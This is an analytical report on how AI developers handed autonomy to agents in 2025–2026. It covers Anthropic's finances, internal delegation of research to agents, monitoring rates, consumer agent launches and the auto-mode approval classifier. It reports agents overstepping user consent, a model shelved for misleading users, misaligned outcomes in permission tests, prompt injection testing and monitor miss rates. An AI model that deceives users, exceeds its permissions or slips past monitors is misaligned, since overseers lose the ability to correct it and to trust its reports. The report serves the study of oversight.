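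Anthropic's results suggest that customers notice such differences. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to users liking Anthropic's models less than rival ones, while Astra impressed people. He also mentions problems with data retention on Anthropic's Fable models and claims of a seasonal lull. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. One quarter can't show which explanation is right, but both unpopular models and saturated demand would give Anthropic a reason to offer agents that can do more unaided, either to win customers back or to give them new uses for agents.

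### Paying for the computers

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. The filing is the fullest account so far of a frontier developer's finances. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the last row is an estimate by Tom's Hardware.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
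| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic uses at least two thirds of its computing to build models and run Claude for internal work, and it pays for this by selling Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. By the end of October, sales were running at $81 billion a year, and the newspaper credits Claude Code in particular for the growth.

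The commitments are much larger. Anthropic has agreed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing over the next decade or so. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The SpaceXAI contract accounts for about $37 billion a year, and Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. The other four, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, total about $66 billion a year, and Anthropic can leave them only in narrow circumstances, such as a supplier's breach of contract.

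In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 19 cents of each dollar of sales on reseller fees and marketing. At that rate, $81 billion in sales would leave about $66 billion, enough to pay for those four contracts and nothing else. The comparison is crude, because the payments start low and grow as the machines arrive. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so it won't run out of money soon, but it has to keep growing quickly.

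Chat could hardly provide that growth. At 3 cents a turn, $103 billion would take more than one paid chat turn a day from every person alive. The same revenue would take about 84 million cached 25-step agent runs a day, and OpenAI's median researcher uses the equivalent of more than 700 such runs a day.

Contracts like these also lower the cost of letting agents keep running. A developer that rents computers by the hour saves money when an agent stops early. A developer that has already paid for the year saves almost nothing, so selling its spare capacity at nearly any price is better than leaving it idle. This matters more when there is spare capacity, and Anthropic has had none. In the filing, it describes having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. Microsoft's minimum payments begin in November 2026, SpaceXAI's capacity should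 be complete in December, and more capacity from Broadcom and AMD follows in 2027. If demand lags behind those deliveries, Anthropic will have a much stronger reason to encourage long, unattended runs than it does now.

### Agents in the developers' own research

A developer can also profit from autonomy without selling it. Agents that write code and run experiments may produce the next model sooner or make the current one cheaper to run. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20% (The Tribune, *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company's core plan is for its models to help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

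Competition pushes companies to take people out of the process. If agents do 80% of a research project almost instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace, the project goes five times faster. If people keep only 10%, it goes ten times faster. Pistillo and colleagues point out, citing Amdahl's law from computing, that each step a company hands over speeds up the project more than the one before. A company that keeps human approval while its rivals drop it falls further behind as the rest of the work speeds up.

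The actual gains are uneven. OpenAI's agents finish, without help, 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 35% of jobs launching runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers told the company that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Agents still rarely did high-level planning in the September data.

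Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, call the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents inside these companies "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and consider it complete when no person is involved in any of the three. Agents have taken over more of the work than of the reviewing or decisions. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August.

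Anthropic has also automated most of its review of agent activity. Its monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people look at about 50. The researchers calculate that people review roughly one record in a million or fewer. The figure covers one internal platform, and the low rate could mean that the monitors are good at choosing what people see. Nobody outside the company can tell, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of its human reviewers.

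Pistillo and colleagues' claim that handoff "will soon be complete" goes further than their evidence. They cite Claude "leading" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work as a sign that agents are taking over high-level decisions, including safety assessments. But they explain in a footnote that "leads" means the agent does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. People still make the go or no-go decisions. The forecast that handoff will be complete in 2027 or 2028 is based on the companies' own expectations.

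Their proposals don't depend on that forecast. They want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force that would write a reporting standard. Developers would then report against it directly to the government, in the reports that state laws and proposed federal laws call for, or both. The measures that the researchers suggest include:

- How often deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something like this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds.
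- How long it takes to deal with a problem, from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run.
- How independently agents work on each type of research task, and how much computing power they can use for experiments without permission.
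- Which decisions the company reserves for people, how often people overrule planted bad proposals from agents, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself.

These measures would be more informative than the numbers developers publish now. OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays measure how much agents run, and Anthropic's 90% of code has little room to rise. Neither figure shows whether the people still involved could catch a serious mistake. Apollo has tested both companies' monitors, so it may gain from a standard that requires more testing, but that is no reason to think the measures are bad.

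Developers have weaker commercial reasons to restrain agents they use internally. They have no customer to lose if such an agent misbehaves, and they gain more from working faster than from any one sale. But the misbehaviour could still harm the developer itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors that misaligned behaviour by its own agents, meaning behaviour at odds with what the company intended, could undermine its research, including its safety research, or introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

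### Commercial reasons for restraint

Scarce computing power is now the main restraint on agents. A developer without spare machines can't sell every long run customers want, and the short-term capacity that Anthropic buys to fill gaps usually costs more. Scarcity also weakens the case for removing permission prompts, because an agent waiting for approval uses few resources, and when the machines are full, another job can use the capacity it frees. But this restraint doesn't depend on how dangerous the agents are. A developer short of machines will favour the customers who pay most, however much autonomy they give their agents, and the shortage may ease in 2027.

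Customers who want control have some leverage. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. A customer of that size could insist on activity logs, spending limits or human approval for certain actions. But the developer can meet such demands with a setting, such as the administrator's switch for Dots on the Enterprise plan, and leave other customers' agents unchanged.

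Some customers want fewer limits, and Anthropic lost business by refusing one of them. The US military wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

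A reputation for safety has so far mattered less to sales than one might expect. Anthropic spent 94 of the filing's 335 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still asked for several times as many shares as it was selling, and it set the price at $83, above the planned $70 to $78. They may have thought the warnings were a formality or the risks remote, or they may have admired the candour. The common explanations for Anthropic's slower third quarter are the quality of its models and the saturation of its market, not customers' fear of its agents. For now, a developer risks more by having the second-best agent than by having a slightly reckless one, though an accident that the public blamed on one company's agent could change this quickly.

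Liability should give developers a reason to protect outsiders, since outsiders can sue. Anthropic warns investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes a further warning that insurers have no experience of covering such losses and may not be able to. Lawyers write risk disclosures partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, so these warnings are better evidence of what might happen than of what Anthropic will do about it.

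The prospect of paying damages gives a developer some reason to guard against ordinary accidents, and how much depends on what courts decide. It gives much less reason to guard against the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a product with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If the product would earn $2 billion, the developer gains by selling it, even if the law makes the developer liable for all the harm.

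## What do developers promise when they sell autonomous agents?

OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026 as "always-on agents built to handle everything", in a post quoted in Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026). The company also advised users to review consequential work, because Dots can still make mistakes. Developers have launched most agents this way since 2025, promising in the headline that the agent will do the job alone and listing further down what it won't do without asking.

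The table covers nine launches. Words in quotation marks are the developer's own, and the rest is paraphrase. The entries for Meta's Muse and Gemini Spark, Google's always-on agent, are based on *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026). For coding products, the last column gives the default, which users can change. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer that keeps a program inside it from reaching anything outside.

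| Launch | Claim about unattended work | Safeguards announced | What still needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | "work continuously for several hours" | Protection against theft of the model and its use for weapons | File edits and commands, in Claude Code |
| Jules (Google), coding agent, May 2025 | Works in the background while the programmer does something else | Own cloud computer; shows its plan first | Merging the finished code |
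| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | "handling complex tasks from start to finish" | Own virtual computer; limited network access; live viewing of critical steps | Purchases and other sensitive steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), September 2025 | "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" | Misuse filters; checkpoints for undoing changes | File edits and commands, in Claude Code |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI), November 2025 | "work on tasks for more than 24 hours" | Sandbox with no internet access by default | Going outside the sandbox |
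| Claude Cowork (Anthropic), office agent, January 2026 | "leaving messages for a coworker" | Reaches only folders and apps the user picks | Significant actions |
| Gemini Spark (Google), by October 2026 | A 24/7 agent that works while the user's device is off | Confirmation step for high-stakes actions | Spending money, sending emails |
| Muse (Meta), September 2026 | Keeps working after the user closes the app | A monitoring system called Sentinel; user control of apps and permissions | Decisions that Muse returns to the user |
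| Dots (OpenAI), September 2026 | "always-on agents built to handle everything" | Custom rules; a separate check before actions; read-only access when unprompted | Changing passwords, permanently deleting data |

The safeguards developers describe have become more relevant to the autonomous agents they sell. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it stressed protections against people stealing the model or using it to make weapons, which have little to do with leaving an agent to work alone for an afternoon. By September 2026, Meta and OpenAI were describing protections for users' accounts and passwords.

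The list of actions that need consent has changed much less. It covers spending money, sending messages, deleting things and leaving a permitted area. None of the launched agents has to ask for consent because it has been running for a long time, so someone who leaves an agent on for a week is asked to approve the same kinds of action as someone who leaves it on for an hour. These checks work well against a single large mistake, such as an unwanted purchase, but less well against many small permitted steps that add up to something the user wouldn't have agreed to.

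### Hours as a selling point

During 2025, developers began to compete on how long their agents could work unaided. In May, Anthropic described a customer's test in which Opus 4 had rewritten software on its own for seven hours. In September, OpenAI announced that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for more than seven hours at a time. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported more than 30 hours for Sonnet 4.5, and in November OpenAI reported more than 24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The always-on products of 2026 made this comparison pointless, since an agent with its own cloud computer can in principle run forever.

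METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a similar-sounding measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of a little under two hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about two hours and 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The developers' figures are about 16 and nine times as large, respectively.

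The developers and METR could both be right, because the developers measured how long the agent ran and METR measured how long the job would take a person. An agent might finish a two-hour human job in ten minutes, or spend 30 hours on it while repeatedly undoing its own work. The developers also reported the longest runs they had seen, while METR used a fixed set of tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time. And "maintaining focus" for 30 hours doesn't mean the agent produced good work.

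A buyer deciding what to delegate needs to know how often an agent succeeds at jobs of a given size, and its running time doesn't show that. OpenAI's estimate of a 35% success rate on its own researchers' four- to eight-hour tasks is closer to what the buyer needs. OpenAI made that estimate almost a year after it advertised runs of more than 24 hours, and for much better models. The comparison is rough because the researchers' tasks were harder to specify than a typical coding job. But a customer who read "24 hours" as three working days of reliable labour would have been badly misled.

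There is less evidence for checking developers' claims about the always-on agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that Dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's own live demonstrations. Shivam reports that Meta has been testing the use of human contractors to take over some phone calls that Muse can't complete, such as calls to book appointments. Users may not be able to tell which calls a contractor finished. If Meta extended the arrangement, the number of completed jobs would be a poor measure of how much the agent did alone.

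### What "always-on" covers

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* draws on the help pages to describe several ways a Dot works, with different limits. On an assigned job, a Dot can operate its own browser and computer. On a schedule, it repeats a check the user has set up, such as looking over the day's calendar each morning. Without instructions, it does the read-only work described earlier, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research, it can save private notes on what it finds but can't control a browser. The user's custom rules can give a Dot more or less freedom in its other work, but they can't lift the limits on proactive research.

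Engadget quotes OpenAI as telling customers that Dots bring them finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". This promise stands out most in the sales pitch, but it describes the most restricted part of the product. Before anyone asks, a Dot reads and takes notes. Anything it then does with what it found has to pass the usual checks.

The checks on assigned work matter more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an automatic review that compares any action that affects the user's accounts or shares information with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Reports differ slightly on the most sensitive steps. Reuters reports that OpenAI requires explicit consent for a password change, while Tom's Guide reports that users must always make the change themselves. The second rule would be stricter, since users who have to make the change themselves can't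 approve it without looking.

OpenAI has tested how well the underlying model stays within its permissions in simulated workplaces, using the confirmation policy that customers get by default. GPT-6 Astra produced outcomes that OpenAI classed as misaligned 3% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide rightly cautions that these tests were deliberately difficult, so 3% is not the expected rate on ordinary tasks. The improvement is substantial, but OpenAI ran the test itself. An always-on agent also takes on far more jobs than a chatbot, so a lower rate per job can still mean more incidents in total.

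The product has also changed quickly since launch. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The number of available app connections had grown from 4,000 to more than 10,000, and Dots could now complete purchases, with the user approving each one and the card details hidden from the agent. OpenAI also advertised that a Dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. Repeated requests are irritating, and reducing them may make users take the remaining ones more seriously. But permission to do something in one job isn't necessarily permission to do it in the next, which Tom's Guide identified as one of the main challenges with an always-on agent.

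At launch, Dots were off on the Enterprise plan until an administrator turned them on. In December OpenAI turned them on by default, free until billing begins on 14 January 2027. It said the free period would give companies time to decide where Dots could help and what controls their teams needed. A company that does nothing will therefore have the agent before it has settled on those controls. An administrator can still switch Dots off, and each Dot keeps its built-in rules, so the change loosens the restraints modestly. It is also what one would expect from a company that wants many paying users in January.

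### What sellers disclose

The best check on safety claims across the industry comes from Staufer and colleagues, whose 2025 AI Agent Index catalogues what developers make public. They began with 95 candidates, found mainly by asking language models to search for agents, and kept 30. To get in, an agent had to:

- work with limited oversight, at level 2 or above on the scale that runs from the user as operator to the user as observer;
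- pursue a broad goal, with at least three tool calls in a row on its own;
- be able to change things in its surroundings as well as read them;
- cope with vague instructions and more than one narrow kind of task;
- be on public sale or release, and usable without software engineering.

Each of the 30 also had to pass the test of prominence or company size described earlier. Twelve were chat products with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms that businesses use to build agents.

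Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its developer, model, approval rules, stop button and safety tests. A second person checked every entry. The researchers worked from public documents and demonstrations, ran no tests of their own and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. They received substantive replies about only four of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Overall, 227 of 1,350 entries were blank, and 135 of those were in the eight safety fields. That means 56% of the safety entries were blank, compared with only about 8% of the rest, so the companies were evidently able to document their agents when they wanted to.

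Frontier developers disclosed more than other sellers. Only four agents had their own system card, a published account of how the developer tested the product. Frontier developers made all four, which were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They also made the only three agents with documented outside testing, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and Manus, a startup, each had information in only one.

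That puts them ahead of a weak field. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only five of the 30 had any internal safety results, so at least five of those ten had none, and probably more if any other seller published some. One reason is that the Index counted only information about the agent, not the model underneath. A frontier developer may have tested the model at length and published the results. But the tools, memory and permissions added to a model change what it can do wrong, so tests of the model alone don't settle whether the agent is safe.

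Frontier developers also treat autonomy differently depending on the customer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks before it checks out of an online shop. In AgentKit, which OpenAI offers to businesses that build their own agents, the guardrails are mostly optional modules, and a finished agent can start work when an email arrives and run with no person involved. Google's Gemini Enterprise also lets agents run this way. Perplexity, which mainly relies on other companies' models, offers consumers a browser, Comet, that carries on without asking once the user has sent a request. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet. On this evidence, frontier developers are more careful than their rivals with consumers and about as permissive with businesses.

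The Index stops at the end of 2025, so it omits the always-on products of 2026 and the system card that OpenAI has since published for Dots. Companies may run tests that they don't publish, so a blank field could mean that a test went badly or that nobody ran one.

### The critics' case

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, state their conclusion in their title, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control passes from people to the software, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a system that writes and runs new code without constraint. They consider values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency and argue that the risks to people grow with each step up, because each bit of control a user gives up is one more place where an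 error can go uncorrected. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported about 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

They do not want agents banned. They accept that partly autonomous agents can be useful, and they prefer systems that keep some human control. By their definition, Dots are not fully autonomous, because users can set rules, watch the work and stop it. But the advertising line "Built to handle everything" invites buyers to stop supervising, and a safeguard that depends on users watching gets weaker if the seller persuades them that supervision is unnecessary.

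In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object to the leading companies' growing focus on generalist agents, systems that can plan and act on almost any task a person can do. They argue that current training methods may give such systems goals nobody chose, including self-preservation, and discuss experiments in which models deceived people. They propose instead a "Scientist AI", trained to explain the world without acting in it and to answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty. Such a system could help with research and check the actions of agents that other people build anyway.

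Their argument is about AI much more capable than a Dot, so today's products provide only indirect evidence about it. But it does raise a problem for the developers' safeguards, because consent and activity logs help only if the agent honestly reports what it is doing. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for its willingness to mislead users, so OpenAI itself treats this as a practical concern.

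### The developers' replies

OpenAI promises in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) to "keep important decisions in your hands". Google and Meta make similar promises, and all three describe much the same methods: consent for sensitive actions, rules that the user sets, and monitoring.

Asking for the user's consent is the best answer to Mitchell and colleagues when the harm comes from one identifiable step and falls on the user. Many of OpenAI's examples work this way. A Dot notices that a television the user bought recently is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Others watch for a rise in an internet bill or for flats within a budget. Most of the value in these examples comes from constant monitoring, and hardly any from acting without permission. A version of Bengio and colleagues' non-acting system could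 do the monitoring. The two sides are further apart on office work. OpenAI describes Dots that sort bug reports, run tests and update the tickets, and much of that would be useless if a person had to approve every entry.

User-set rules protect the user but do little for outsiders, whom nobody consults. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and raising concerns about how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta answered that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. That reply addresses customers' security, but Amazon would have had no say even if users had given Muse every permission on offer. For every launch in the table, the consent column omits who else must agree before the agent acts.

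Monitoring addresses the deeper worry better, because it doesn't rely on the agent to ask. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and combines several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single one. It concedes that monitoring is only as good as the monitor's ability to detect bad behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI measures how well its monitors detect bad behaviour before deployment, which is more than a promise, but outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how well they work on customers' agents.

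### OpenAI's advice in 2023

OpenAI had considered most of these issues before it had many agents to sell. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at the company, defines how agentic a system is by how far it can adaptably pursue complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. It suggests seven practices for developers, deployers and users, and presents them as a starting point for discussion, with open questions, rather than as commitments.

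Dots closely follow several of the paper's seven recommendations. The paper recommended limiting what an agent can do and requiring approval for some actions, and Dots do both. It also recommended sensible default behaviour, automatic monitoring by another AI system and activity that users can read. Dots come with built-in rules and an automatic review, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes a new view of what a Dot is working on, watching and has finished. The paper also recommended that people be able to stop an agent at any time, and users can stop a Dot's tasks from the same view. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found four agents in the Index, none from a frontier developer, that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

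Another practice was to make agents traceable, for example by giving each one an identifier, so that outsiders could find out who was responsible for it. ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites, and was the only agent in the Index to do so. Six others disguised their traffic as that of an ordinary person using Chrome. Traceability helps outsiders more than customers, which may be why so few sellers provide it. The Amazon dispute suggests that websites will start to require it.

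The remaining practice, evaluating whether an agent suits its task, fits an always-on product least well. The 2023 advice was to test an agent on the specific job, in conditions as close as possible to real use. A company can do that for an agent that processes invoices, but not for one that connects to 10,000 apps and is supposed to find its own work. OpenAI tests Dots in general, and customers find out how they perform on a particular job. Because Dots are on by default in Enterprise accounts, customers may find out after the job has started.

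Shavit and colleagues also warned that a person who lacks the time or context to judge an approval request may grant it anyway, in which case the request adds delay but little safety.

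## Why did developers stop asking users to approve each action?

Anthropic now has data that support Shavit and colleagues' warning and has used them to justify dropping most approval requests from its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this setting "purposefully conservative" but acknowledges that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

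Anthropic introduced auto mode in that post, on 24 March, as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan. A second model, called the classifier, handles most approvals in place of the user. It compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and blocks anything that looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, because programmers can undo an edit. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to carry on or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary permission prompts return. Anthropic still advised customers to use auto mode in isolated environments, because the classifier would sometimes allow a risky action.

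The default changed within five months. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's tokens. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps, which people use for many things besides programming.

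By 12 November, automatic approval was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide. Sessions launched by scripts, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and accounts set up for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. Users can switch back with a keystroke. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some actions, such as deleting certain critical folders, are not approved automatically in any mode unless the user has turned off that protection.

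### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Anthropic infers that many people click through the individual prompts by reflex.

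The 97% is weak evidence by itself. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex can't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would have done the job differently, but they rarely care how an agent carries out a single command, like listing the files in a folder.

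Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips almost all checks, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, traces 105 of the incidents partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few incidents involved both).

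Those 31 cases suggest that the prompts are partly to blame. A typical prompt shows the command that the agent wants to run and leaves the user to work out what it would do to their files. Earlier studies of software, cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), similarly found that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that how well a warning works depends heavily on its design. Developers design the prompts, so users' inattention is partly a result of developers' choices.

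### What Anthropic tested

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

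The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing at stake, so programmers protecting their own company's code would probably do better. But they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier. The finding probably holds for obviously dangerous commands.

The experiment is less clear about why people miss dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made them much worse. But fatigue doesn't explain why they missed most of the commands near the start. Some testers may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test project. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue but might do little about these other causes.

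Actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them are a harder test. Before launch, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped inside the company, typically by doing something drastic to fulfil a legitimate request. Its automated check missed 17% of these, or about nine, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the misses involved a wrong judgement about whether the user had consented to the action. Users have an advantage over any classifier here because they know what they meant. The paid testers lacked this advantage because the project wasn't theirs.

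Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

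This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose whether to turn on auto mode, which was still optional in May and June. Those who did may have been more skilled, or may have saved it for safer jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are a small and unusual share of the total. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily, perhaps because a block draws attention to them, the auto-mode figure will include more harmless sessions and be too low.

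Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in all the tests it cites. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and recommended fixes, after which the miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. None of Trajectory's 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with the checks switched off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems also let some overreach through.

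Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 17% miss rate and its own caveats, but it changed its standard of comparison. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user "clicking through prompts", and concluded that it is. Both statements can be true, but a default applies to careful users as well as average ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems.

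### Fewer and larger approvals

Anthropic compared auto mode with frequent small approvals. It didn't test a version of Claude Code that asks rarely and only about important actions, which is the obvious alternative if the problem is too many prompts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for that alternative by treating human attention as limited. It compares two hypothetical approval systems for the same coding agent. One asks the user five times, and the user reads each request. The other asks 300 times, and the user, who has fallen into the habit of approving, approves a malicious action near the end. The second system has more human oversight but a worse outcome. If this is right, the safest number of prompts is well below one per action but not necessarily close to zero.

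A sandbox can remove most prompts without handing decisions to a model, because the agent needs approval only to leave the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, sandboxing cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a sandbox takes work to set up, and it protects users only if they configure it correctly. Anthropic also objects that a sandbox gets in the way of jobs that need the internet or the rest of the computer.

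Developers could instead ask users to approve a plan at the start. In Anthropic's own figures, users rejected 39% of plans, which is the best evidence that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Anthropic could therefore have relied on plan approval. But approving a plan doesn't stop an agent from going beyond it, and reviewing the finished code doesn't reveal everything the agent did along the way. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kind of action without a close look.

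GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has released something closer to the untested version. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, describes a setting available since 26 October in which a language model approves only the actions it classes as clearly safe and leaves the rest to a person. In Claude Code, an action that the classifier flags as risky usually goes back to Claude, which looks for another way to finish the job. GitHub's setting keeps the user involved in doubtful cases, but the agent may sit idle until the user returns.

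In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over. Researchers have proposed permission systems that need less of the user's attention and strictly enforce the user's rules, but Michael and Roesner found that companies had largely not achieved this in their products.

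Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to the review of finished work. Claude Ship, launched on 23 November, includes an agent that can approve code changes without a person where a company's rules permit it (Spargo, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*). Several customers that Anthropic cited in August, including Adobe, ran auto mode on the understanding that engineers would review the finished code. A company that turns on both features for the same routine changes may have nobody checking either the steps or the result. It can reserve riskier changes for people, and Claude Ship has a trial setting that lists the changes it would have approved without approving them.

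### Harm per session and total harm

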